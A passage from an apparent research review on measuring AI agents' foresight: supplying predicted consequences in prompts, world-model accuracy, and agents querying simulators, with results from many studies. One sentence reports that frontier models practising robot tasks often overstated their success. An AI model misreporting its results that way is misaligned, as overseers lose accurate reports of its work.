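Gao and colleagues compared real and predicted consequences in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions. The researchers obtained the next state for each distinct action, either by taking the action in a copy of the game or by having a world model predict the result. A critic, a separate network trained to estimate the agent's chance of finishing the task, scored each next state. The agent then took the action whose next state scored highest.

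| How the action was chosen | Success in 274 games |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, with next states from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with next states from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with true next states | 70.4% |

The agent never saw these consequences. The critic made every choice, so the experiment measures how much accurate consequences help a critic that judges them well. It doesn't show how the agent would respond if told them, and the same gain could occur even if the agent would have ignored the information.

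The results suggest that an imperfect world model can be good enough to rank options one step ahead. Agents gained 9.5 points with the trained model, compared with 13.5 points with true next states. The gains were smaller for better agents. At the end of longer training runs, when agents already succeeded about 90% of the time, true next states added 4 or 5 points.

A copy of the game contains the location of every object, including those the agent hasn't found yet. In a further check, the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the true next states, and success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from facts that the agent could not have worked out by planning. If an agent in a foresight test switches options after learning which cabinet holds the plate, it may have lacked only that fact. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can run each option in many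 versions of the environment that all fit what the agent has seen, and report the spread of outcomes.

Gao and colleagues also checked the critic against success rates estimated from three rollouts, or continuations of the game, after each action. Among 195 pairs of actions whose estimated rates differed, the critic's ranking matched the estimates only 57% of the time. Sampling error probably accounts for some of the mismatch, since there is a 69% chance that two actions that each succeed half the time will get different estimates from three rollouts each. The critic's ranking matched the estimates in 11 of the 12 pairs where one action succeeded in all three rollouts and the other in none.

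### When other players also act

Outcomes are harder to predict when they depend on other people's decisions. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out together. An existing game-playing program chose the agent's orders, and a language model predicted the board after each round. The agent succeeded if, after ten rounds, it had at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as at the start. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the real game, where the opponents responded to the true board.

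| World model | Orders the model received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | The agent's only | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | The agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All players' | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When the models had to guess what the other players would do, plans appeared to succeed about twice as often as they did when replayed in the real game. Part of this gap arises because a replayed plan is a fixed list of orders that can't adapt to a changed board. But the same program succeeded only 65.0% of the time when it played the real game directly and could adapt, so an experimenter who used either model's estimate of the agent's chance of success would overstate it by about 18 percentage points.

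The models also misjudged the difference between options. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and looked at cases where this made no difference to the real board. Given only the agent's orders, the two models they had trained on past games wrongly predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases. Given everyone's orders, they did so in 33% and 29%. These errors arise partly because the model may assume different moves by the opponents for each option. Where players move at the same time, the experimenter can prevent this by sampling a set of opponents' moves and using it for every option. Repeating this with many sets gives a range of outcomes, which fits Ni and colleagues' advice to plan for a distribution of other players' actions.

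Searching for the best plan inside a flawed model makes the overestimate worse, because the search favours plans that the model overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to plans that would never succeed in reality. If ten plans are each worth 10 and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth 13.1 on average. Ni and colleagues found that as a Diplomacy agent considered more candidate orders, the predicted gain from its pick rose but the real gain did not. It is therefore risky to use a learned model to compute optimal play as the continuation policy. An experimenter who does this should test the chosen plan in the real environment before promising its payoff to the agent.

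### Reporting uncertainty and ending the rollout

Suppose option B pays 12 in 24 of 40 rollouts and nothing in the rest. The agent should be told the payoff, when it arrives and its estimated probability of 0.6. Giving only the average, 7.2, would hide the risk and describe an outcome that never happens. An agent that rejects B after seeing the probability may dislike the risk rather than the delay, so guaranteed payoffs make the test easier to interpret where the environment allows them. The payoffs should also be undiscounted, because discounting would add the experimenter's time preference to the message.

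The experimenter also needs to know how precise the estimate is. Twenty-four successes in 40 rollouts give a rate of 0.60, with a 95% margin of about 0.15 either way. B beats A only if the 12 arrives more than half the time, and the range of 0.45 to 0.75 includes rates below half. Narrowing the margin to 0.10 would take about 100 rollouts. If the range still includes the break-even point, it is better to leave that decision out of the test, since the experimenter can't tell which option yields more.

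A rollout that ends too early leaves out the same later consequences that the agent misses. Stopping at step three would show a payoff of 4 for B and 10 for A, which an agent with h = 3 already computes. Each rollout should continue until the task ends or the options no longer lead to different payoffs, and the rollouts for both options should end on the same date. If running them that far is impractical, the experimenter can extend a sample of rollouts and check whether the better option changes.

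Another solution is to stop predicting early and estimate the value of the rest, as the critic does in ALFWorld. But telling an agent that B leaves it with a 70% chance of success doesn't tell it what would happen after choosing B. The agent may switch because it trusts the score, much as it might follow a recommendation. If only a learned model is available, it is better to choose tasks whose delayed payoff arrives beyond the agent's suspected horizon but before the model's predictions become unreliable.

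## Telling the agent the consequences in its prompt

The simplest way to give a language-model agent the computed consequences is to add them to its prompt, the text it reads before it chooses. Some formats for presenting the consequences leave out facts that the agent needs to apply its own preferences.

In the running example, option A gives 10 now, and option B gives 4 now and 12 after five steps. Suppose B is binding, so the 12 arrives whatever the agent does next. The experimenter could describe the two options in at least four ways.

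| Format | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Dated list | Option A: 10 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 5. Option B: 4 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 4, 12 at step 5. |
| Single total | Option A: 10. Option B: 16. |
| Verbal summary | Option A makes one good payment at once. Option B makes a smaller payment at once and a bigger one later. |
| Raw simulation record | Run A: t=0 paid=10 balance=10 status=closed; t=1 paid=0 balance=10 status=closed; and so on to t=5. Run B: t=0 paid=4 balance=4 status=open; t=1 paid=0 balance=4 status=open; and so on to t=5 paid=12 balance=16 status=closed. |

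The dated list gives every payment and its date, so the agent only has to weigh the payments and add them up. The total is already added up but leaves out the dates.

The verbal summary keeps the order of events but drops the amounts. It would still be true if B paid 4 now and 5 later, in which case even a perfectly patient agent should choose A. A more specific sentence, such as "Option B pays 4 now and 12 five steps from now", is as informative as the list.

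The raw record includes everything, but the agent has to find the few numbers that matter, and the record of a long task can run to thousands of lines. This record also contains a running balance, so an agent can skip to the last line, compare 10 with 16, and choose by the total, even though the record includes the dates.

### How a total hides the agent's discounting

An agent with unlimited lookahead and γ = 0.8 values B at 7.9 and chooses A. Suppose its prompt now contains only the totals, 10 for A and 16 for B. If the agent treats these as the values to compare, it switches to B. It had already foreseen B's later reward of 12, and it switches because the totals don't discount a reward that arrives five steps later. An experimenter who sees this shift toward the later reward would wrongly conclude that the agent had limited foresight.

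All four agents below choose A in the baseline arm.

| Agent | Choice with the dated list | Choice with totals taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Computes only three steps ahead, γ = 1 | B | B |
| Unlimited lookahead, γ = 0.8 | A | B |
| Computes only three steps ahead, γ = 0.85 | A | B |
| Knows of payoffs after step 3 but gives them no weight | A | B |

Only the first agent chooses A purely because of limited foresight, and only the dated list sets it apart from the others.

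An agent that distrusts the totals can still choose wrongly. It can see that B yields 4 now and infer that another 12 is coming, but it has to guess when unless it has worked that out itself. At γ = 0.8, B is the better option only if the 12 arrives within three steps. An agent that considers steps one to five equally likely gives B an average score of 10.5 and chooses it, although it would reject B if it knew when the 12 would arrive.

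This weakens the evidence from a shift considerably. The earlier calculation assumed that an agent with a short-horizon preference shifts only 10% of the time, and a shift then raised the probability of limited foresight from 0.50 to 0.85. If totals make such an agent shift 70% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.62. At 80%, a shift doesn't distinguish limited foresight from a short-horizon preference at all.

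Discounting the total before reporting it would add the experimenter's own time preference to the message. B looks better than A with γ = 0.9, where B's discounted total is 11.1, but worse with γ = 0.8, where it is 7.9. The order flips at about γ = 0.87.

Giving only the totals is harmless when the task tells the agent to finish with the highest total reward, because the dates then don't affect which choice is right. The totals can also serve as an extra test condition. An agent that picks A when given the dated list and B when given the totals may be discounting later rewards, or it may have failed to add 4 and 12. A third version that gives both the dates and the totals helps to distinguish these explanations. An agent that only needed help with the addition should now choose B, while an agent that discounts can still use the dates to choose A.

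When a task has many payments, the experimenter may want to group them by period to shorten the list. This is safe if the agent would make the same choice for every possible date within the period. For example, if the prompt says that the 12 arrives "between steps 4 and 6", an agent with γ = 0.8 scores B between 7.1 and 8.9 and chooses A either way. With "between steps 3 and 5", B's score ranges from 7.9 to 10.1, so it could fall below or above A's score of 10, depending on the exact step.

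### Reward shaping and the discount inside a future value

The mathematics behind this trap comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Learning is slow when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, so researchers often add earlier rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Badly chosen added rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures to added rewards that lack a particular form.

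The safe form gives each situation s a number φ(s), called its potential. An agent that moves from s to s′ and earns r receives instead

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over two steps, the first addition is γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁). The two terms containing φ(s₁) cancel, and the same thing happens at every later step. After H steps, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) sets out, all that remains is

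γᴴφ(s_H) − φ(s₀)

The second term is the same whichever option the agent picks. The first term shrinks toward zero as H grows, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. So over an unlimited horizon, the additions don't change which course of action is best.

For an agent that looks only at its next reward, H is 1, and the first term doesn't vanish and stands in for everything after the first step. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) point out in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent can still choose optimally if the potential of each situation equals its optimal value, meaning the highest discounted total obtainable from there. The sum r + γφ(s′) then already includes every later payoff.

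In the A/B example, nothing remains to be earned after A, so the potential there is 0. After B, the 12 is four steps away, so the potential is 12γ⁴. The potential at the start is the score of the better option.

| γ used to compute the potentials | Potential after B | A's shaped reward | B's shaped reward | One-step chooser takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −6 | 0 | B |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | −1.1 | 0 | B |
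| 0.8 | 4.9 | 0 | −2.1 | A |

In every row, the same agent takes the larger immediate reward and ignores the future. Its choice changes only because the person who computed the potentials used a different discount factor. The totals of 10 and 16 differ by 6, as do the shaped rewards in the top row, so giving an agent those totals amounts to shaping its reward with γ = 1. An agent that doesn't care about later payoffs can still choose B, because the totals include those payoffs in numbers it can compare now.

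Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, ran into the same mismatch when they wanted to use estimates from planning software as potentials for agents that discount. The software estimates the undiscounted cost of reaching a goal, which is the number of steps left if each step costs 1. For a goal ten steps away, that cost is 10, but the discounted cost with γ = 0.8 is 4.5, so even a perfect estimate of the undiscounted cost is the wrong potential for the agent.

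They solved this by treating the estimate as a series of single-step costs and discounting each one. This works because each unit of cost belongs to a known step. A total of 16 for option B can't be split up this way because it doesn't show when the payments arrive.

Future values also depend on the continuation policy. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells, where the best plan is to keep moving right but a small reward is close by on the left. They halved the learning agent's discount factor and gave the agent values to make up for the lost foresight. The agent found the best plan when the values were computed from a policy that moved at random, but not when they were computed from a short-sighted policy, even though the short-sighted policy earned more from the starting cell. The random policy's values were more useful because they rose and fell across the cells in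 roughly the same way as the optimal values.

A dated list of payments avoids the discounting problem because the agent applies its own weights, but it still depends on the continuation policy.

### Physics results in the prompt

An early experiment found that a short statement of an outcome can help a language model, but how much it helps depends on the model's ability to use it. In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked models roughly 3,900 physics questions, such as which of two balls of different mass lands first when dropped from the same height. A second language model translated each question into code for a physics simulator, and a program turned the result into a one-line hint, for example that the two balls take the same time to land. The researchers then added the hint to the prompt.

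They also altered the hints to find out which part mattered. These are the results for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Text added to the question | Accuracy with no worked examples | Accuracy with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| Correct simulation result | 51.9% | 84.2% |
| Correct result without the label "Hints:" | 51.0% | 83.0% |
| Result about a different physical quantity | 30.4% | 54.3% |
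| Wrong result | 24.6% | 39.6% |

Removing the label made little difference, so the content of the hint produced most of the gain. The hints about a different quantity are the closest thing to a placebo, although a result about acceleration can help answer a question about velocity. With five examples, these hints raised accuracy by 16 points, about a third of the 46 points gained from correct hints.

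The same kind of hint helped a smaller model far less. With five examples, it raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by 10 points. Even the large model answered only 30.3% of the free-fall questions correctly with the hint but no examples, compared with 89.8% with both. In a foresight test, a comprehension check should catch a model that has this much trouble with the format.

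These questions have right answers, and a model can often find them by restating the hint. *Mind's Eye* therefore shows that models can take in a stated outcome, but it doesn't involve a choice between a sooner and a later reward.

Current models still benefit from simulation on some physics questions. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with answers based on a simulated video. On questions about what a fluid would have done under changed conditions, simulation beat reasoning by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, simulation did up to 27 points worse. It helped most with questions about what would follow from a change, the type most similar to asking what an option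 leads to.

### Turning simulation records into events

Simulators usually produce positions and speeds at every moment, which is too much detail for a prompt. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) converts these records into short lists of events. The method starts with 12 event labels for each environment, such as "cushion rebound" in a pool game. A search procedure then uses a language model to write and improve small programs that detect each event. Each entry in the resulting list gives the event, its time and the objects involved.

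They tested the lists in three physics games that gave a model up to ten attempts at each puzzle, with feedback after each attempt. The feedback was either a set of images of the attempt or the opening image with a list of events. With the event list, the success rate of Qwen 3.6 35B rose from 45.8% to 80.7% in the pool game, from 40.0% to 54.5% in a game about removing obstacles, and from 13.4% to 21.9% in a game about making two objects touch. The model also needed fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) to summarise a pool shot, using 964 with the event list and 5,505 with the images.

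This is good evidence that event lists work better than images, but Memery and Subr didn't compare the lists with a raw log of numbers. Their lists also described attempts the model had already made, whereas a foresight test describes options the agent hasn't yet taken.

The choice of events mattered too. In the obstacle game, labels chosen by people led to a success rate of 54.5%, compared with 45.3% for labels suggested by a language model. In the pool game, the two did equally well. Some detection programs were unreliable, and one reported rolling or spinning at every time step. If the list leaves out the event that produces B's 12, a far-sighted agent will stay with A. An experimenter who summarises rollouts like this should therefore choose the events before looking at which option wins, use the same detectors for both options and compare a sample of the lists with the full records.

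### A test with real web pages

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, ran an early version of the supplied-consequences test. They took 100 user instructions from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum, and had people carry them out to establish the correct action at each step. They then gave a model the instruction, the current page and ten possible actions, one of them correct. In one condition, they also gave it the page that each action would lead to.

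Four models picked the correct action 49% of the time on average without the next pages. Giving GPT-4o those pages raised its accuracy from 53% to 73%. Chae and colleagues report improvements of up to 38%, which matches GPT-4o's 20-point gain divided by its starting accuracy.

They also tested foresight directly by showing each model a page and the correct action, then asking it to pick the resulting page from two similar candidates. The average accuracy was 54.75%, when guessing would give 50%. The models were poor at predicting what their actions would do, and they chose better when they didn't have to predict it. Limited foresight should produce this pattern, and the two results together are stronger evidence for it than a shift in choices alone.

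The test still differs greatly from the A/B decision. The next pages showed only one step ahead, so they left out any consequence that took longer to appear. The user's instruction set the goal, so a preference for sooner rewards had little chance to affect the choice. As in ALFWorld, seeing the next state can also give the agent facts it could not have worked out by planning, such as the price of an item behind a link. Developers have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

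Chae and colleagues then built an agent that used predicted pages. A web page in text form is about 4,000 tokens long, so ten predicted pages would add roughly 40,000 tokens to a prompt, most of them repeated from the current page. They therefore listed the elements that each action updated, deleted or added, and had a language model turn the list into a short description. They trained one world model to predict these descriptions and another to predict whole pages. A separate model scored the predictions and chose the action.

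On 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 22.0% of the time with short descriptions, 14.5% with whole pages and 18.0% with no predicted pages. Short descriptions did best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because each format had its own world model and whole pages are harder to predict. Of 50 faulty short descriptions that the researchers examined, 24% were correct but too general to be useful, such as one that predicted only various features related to orders. A vague verbal summary of option B has the same weakness.

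In another experiment, the agent itself read a predicted consequence. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 11.6% of map tasks unaided. When it saw the predicted result of the action it had proposed and could revise that action, it succeeded on 13.4%. When the separate model scored the predicted results of several actions, success rose to 22.3%. The agent may have used the information poorly, but it also saw the result of only one action and had nothing to compare it with. A foresight test should therefore show the consequences of all the options side by side, before the agent commits to one.

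### Newer tests on phone apps

More recent tests of this kind use phone apps, and their results are less encouraging. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took 3,000 steps from recordings of phone tasks. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposed up to three actions at each step, and a world model predicted the screen each would produce. The small model's first choice matched the recorded action 43.8% of the time, and at least one of its proposals matched 56.1% of the time, so choosing better among the proposals could add at most 12.3 percentage points.

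The researchers then gave the same predicted screens to different models and let each choose among the actions. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 1.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell by 1.4 points when Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged its own proposals. Since the predictions were identical, the differences came from the models that read them. Even Opus 4.8 improved about 220 choices but made 145 new mistakes, for a net gain of 75 correct choices.

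These figures don't show how much the predictions contributed, because the comparison was with the small model's first choice, and Opus 4.8 might have improved on that without seeing any predictions. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) describes a design that deals with this problem. A model rates the same actions with and without the predicted next screens, and in a third condition it simply picks the best action. Comparing the three conditions separates the benefit of rating each action individually from the benefit of seeing the predicted next screen.

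Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison. They trained two versions of one evaluator on the same recorded actions but gave predicted screens to only one, then measured how often each version scored a matching action above a non-matching one. In two sets of actions, the predictions changed this rate by less than 0.001.

One explanation is that the current screen usually makes it clear what a tap will do, and the evaluator had already learned which taps were right. An agent that gains nothing from being shown such consequences may have known them already, so the result doesn't show that it is indifferent to them. A foresight test needs decisions whose outcomes the agent has been shown not to predict. Chae and colleagues showed this with their two-page test. For longer delays, testers can check by asking the agent what it expects to happen.

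Tang and colleagues also found that Opus 4.8's gain fell from 2.5 to 1.2 points when they converted the predicted screens into plain text or a structured list of screen elements. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) reports that images generated from code guided capable agents effectively in familiar settings, but text predictions worked better in live use and in unfamiliar apps. Because neither format is best everywhere, an experimenter should try several on the model under test, using decisions that won't appear in the experiment.

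A description can also be much shorter than a screen and still contain what an agent needs to judge an action. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, give the example of a "Send" button that leads to a login page. The agent only needs to know that it will have to log in. They also found that models trained to predict whole screens often reproduced the current screen almost unchanged, even when the real next screen looked very different. Such predictions would make the options look alike, as Gu and colleagues' longer predictions did.

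## Letting the agent query a simulator

An experimenter can give the agent a simulator to try out its options before it acts, instead of writing the consequences into the prompt. In the running example, the agent could simulate option B, see that it yields 4 now and 12 at step five, and then make its real choice.

Querying a simulator requires more of the agent than reading the consequences in its prompt. Besides reading the results correctly and acting on them, the agent has to decide that the simulator is worth using and choose a useful query.

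Asking a useful question is a particular problem in a test of foresight, because a short-sighted agent may simulate too few steps. An agent with h = 3 might simulate each option for three steps, see 10 from A and 4 from B, and choose A. It would still not know about the 12 that comes later, even though it used an accurate simulator.

### An accurate simulator that rarely helped

The main study of this arrangement is *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, finding a target in a 3D indoor scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state, so it avoided the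 wrong predictions that were a problem in the Diplomacy experiments.

Each model played about 680 episodes in each of three modes. In the first, it was not told that a simulator existed. In the second, it could use the simulator or act directly. In the third, it had instructions in its prompt to simulate every action before taking it.

| Model | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, forced | Episodes with a query when optional |
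|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Two models scored one or two points higher with optional access to the simulator, and six scored lower. All nine did worse when they had to use it. The paper's abstract puts the losses at up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost eight points when access was optional and GPT-5-mini lost 25 when use was forced.

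The abstract also says that some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time. That figure refers to a second set of tests, in which the models answered multiple-choice questions about images and could ask a video generator to show them a changed scene. GPT-5 never used the generator. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one point when the generator was available.

### What went wrong

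Qian and colleagues read 60 cases to find out why outcomes changed, and listed reasons why simulation had helped or hurt. GPT-4o then labelled all the cases by comparing the transcripts with and without the simulator. Its main label matched the human label in 82% of the 60 cases that the researchers had read.

In the agent tasks, the most common problems were action loops and over-planning, in which the agent kept revising its plan without making progress. Agents also made wasteful queries, misread the results or lost track of the task. On the image questions, vague requests produced ambiguous pictures, which misled the model. Agents tended to simulate one guess to confirm it rather than simulate several options and compare them.

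These labels should be read with some caution, because outcomes often changed for reasons other than querying the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B queried it in only one of 300 navigation episodes, yet 46 episodes went from failure to success and 47 from success to failure compared with runs whose prompt didn't mention the simulator. The longer prompt or ordinary variation between runs must account for nearly all of these changes.

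The rules also limited each episode to 15 turns, and each simulation used one. Under forced use, GPT-4o-mini ran an average of 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real actions. Without the simulator, it averaged 9.3 turns. Its drop from 27% to 4% is therefore weak evidence that it misunderstood the simulation results. Qian and colleagues' figures average 8.6 turns without the simulator and 12.7 under forced use, although they report no meaningful difference in episode length between the modes.

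The turn limit doesn't explain all the results. In the frozen lake task, which takes few turns, forcing the agent to use the simulator raised GPT-5's success rate from 77% to 91%. But it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 59% to 39%, even though that model's episodes averaged only six turns.

Two other features of the set-up matter for testing foresight. The prompts described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", even though it came from a copy of the real environment, so an agent that gave the results little weight was arguably following instructions. The agents could also take at most three actions per turn, and every simulation started from the real current state. A query therefore probably reached no more than three actions ahead and would have missed a payoff at step five.

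Some queries had little to do with foresight. For example, the robot-arm prompt suggested simulating a grasp to learn which of two cubes was at a given position, a fact about the present.

### Why not querying isn't indifference

Agents evidently ignore simulators for reasons other than a preference for early rewards, so an agent that ignores the simulator and takes option A hasn't shown that it is indifferent to the future. The models in Qian and colleagues' study used simulation least on the image questions, which involve no delayed payoffs. GPT-5 also made no queries in 11% of the agent episodes in which the prompt required them.

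If an agent doesn't query the simulator, that may be slight evidence of a short-horizon preference, because an agent that gives no weight to later payoffs has less reason to look for them. It is much stronger evidence if the agent is told the consequences and doesn't respond to them.

The earlier calculation shows how much weaker the evidence from a null result becomes. It gave an agent with limited foresight an 80% chance of switching to B after being told about the 12. Suppose the agent must now find the 12 itself, that it queries the simulator in 21% of decisions (GPT-5's rate per episode), and that 80% of those queries reach step five. It then learns about the 12 in only 17% of decisions, so its chance of switching falls to 13%. If the chance of finding the 12 is the same for all three causes, a null result changes the probabilities as follows.

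| Cause | Prior | No shift after being told | No shift with an optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Short-horizon preference | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Failure to use | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With an optional simulator, the experimenter ends up almost where they started.

An agent that is told the consequences doesn't have to decide to use a simulator and then query it, and some recent models handle the remaining steps well. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) took 1,590 decisions from the household game ALFWorld and used planning software to find the best of four actions in each. A model rated each action after reading a note about it. When the note gave the true next observation, the accuracy of three open models rose by 8 to 11 points. When the model wrote its own prediction instead, accuracy barely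 changed. Swapping the true observations between actions lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which shows that the models were using what they read.

Not all of this gain came from better foresight. When Chen and Chen hid the objects that each action would newly reveal, the gain for the two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, fell from more than 8 points to about 2.5. The notes also covered only one step ahead.

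Their full-episode results show that a gain from simulation can also mislead an experimenter. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 81.3% of the time with no notes, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true observations. But when it imagined the target object in a place it hadn't visited and went there, the object was missing about two thirds of the time. Notes that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier raised success to 87.3%. Much of the benefit of simulating seems to have come from reminding the agent of relevant facts at the right moment. An agent that switches to B after running a simulation may likewise have needed a reminder of something it already knew.

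### Training agents to use simulators

Developers can train an agent to decide when to query a simulator and what to ask for. Yu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that queried least in Qian and colleagues' agent tasks. The trained model reads a question about a scene and decides whether to request imagined views from other positions and, if so, which movements to simulate. A separate model then answers the question.

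They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for each simulated movement. The penalty was 0.5 for a wrong answer without a query or for output that the software couldn't read. Training raised accuracy from 61.3% to 69.3%, while queries rose from 1.8 to 3.0 per question. A method that always simulated made 12.3 queries per question and scored 66.7%, so the trained model was better at choosing its queries. Training left the answering model unchanged, so the gain came from deciding when to query and what to ask. However, the questions were spatial and involved no delayed rewards.

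This reward can favor querying even when querying makes a correct answer less likely. If the chance of a correct answer without a query is 40%, an agent that skips the simulator gets an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. A query with two movements subtracts 0.2 from the reward, so querying gives a higher average reward as long as the chance of a correct answer afterwards is above 30%. An agent trained this way might query often in a foresight test because of its training reward, so frequent querying wouldn't show that it cares about later payoffs.

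Other methods train the agent to simulate within its own reasoning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes a system called Dyna-Mind. It first learns from examples of simulating several actions, comparing them and choosing one, then tries its plans in the real environment and learns from the true outcomes. Its developers found that better simulations were associated with higher task success. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also describes *Imagine-then-Plan*, which chooses how many steps to simulate. This could help an agent that would otherwise stop at step three, provided it learns to look further when the benefit comes late.

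Software around the agent can also run the simulations, so the agent never has to decide whether to ask. *ParallelWorld* (2026) restores the simulator to the same state before it tries each action. Showing the agent all the results would supply it with the consequences of each action. If the software instead chooses the action itself, as the critic did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the experiment doesn't test how the agent responds to them.

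Li and colleagues cite Qian and colleagues' study as a sign that agent designs don't yet make good use of world models. The problems they list for future work are when to query a world model, how far to trust its answer and how to correct a wrong prediction.

### Newer models

None of these later papers repeats Qian and colleagues' test on newer models, and the original study left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still gain so little from an optional simulator, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

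*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that frontier models can learn robot tasks in simulation, often building their own tools. They learn faster when they can see the simulator's internal state, and they retain what they learned when they lose that access. This is a much more capable use of simulation than Qian and colleagues saw. But the models were practising a task over time, not checking the consequences of one choice. They also often overstated their success.

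Some recent models still struggle to judge when to look at information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with a game in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. The agent cannot change a fact once it has read it, so reading the wrong record prevents the change it needs to make. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all played optimally without this rule. With it, these models and the older GPT-4o-mini read the harmful record in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did. Adding a reminder to every record prevented most of these mistakes in Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, so these models could work out the consequence but often didn't do so unprompted. The game has no simulator, and the mistake is looking too much, but the same weakness could affect an agent's decision about when to simulate.

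Newer models are still sensitive to the quality of predictions. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a Gemma-4 agent the predicted result of its action. Perfect predictions made its choices more accurate and noisy ones made them less accurate. Their system therefore hides the world model's low-confidence predictions.

### When to use the query version

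Optional access is the right test of how a deployed agent would behave with a simulator. For example, a company might plan to give its coding agent a copy of a live database so that it can try risky changes there first. Testers who tell the agent what each change would do can't learn whether it would use the copy. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) identifies agents that call outside software as good candidates for such simulators, because their actions can change things the agents can't see.

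For this purpose, the experimenter should keep the conditions of deployment, including any time, compute or money that simulating takes. To learn about foresight too, they can add a supplied arm, in which the agent faces the same decisions but is told the consequences. Suppose the agent picks B in 20% of decisions in the baseline arm, 60% in the supplied arm and 25% with an optional simulator. The agent can use the information but rarely obtains it, so training it to query the simulator is a sensible next step. If it picks B only 25% of the time in the supplied arm too, training it to query more is unlikely to help much on its own.

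If the simulator is part of the foresight test, simulations shouldn't use up turns for real actions, and a query should be able to reach the late payoff. The prompt should describe the simulator's accuracy truthfully. The experimenter can then check the query log to see whether the agent simulated both options and whether the 12 ever appeared in a result. If the 12 appeared and the agent still chose A, the experimenter can ask the agent what the simulations showed.

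## Checking that the agent understood

An agent that reads about option B's later payment of 12 and still chooses option A may have misread the message. A comprehension check can detect this, but only if its questions test for the mistakes that language models make.

### How models misread consequences

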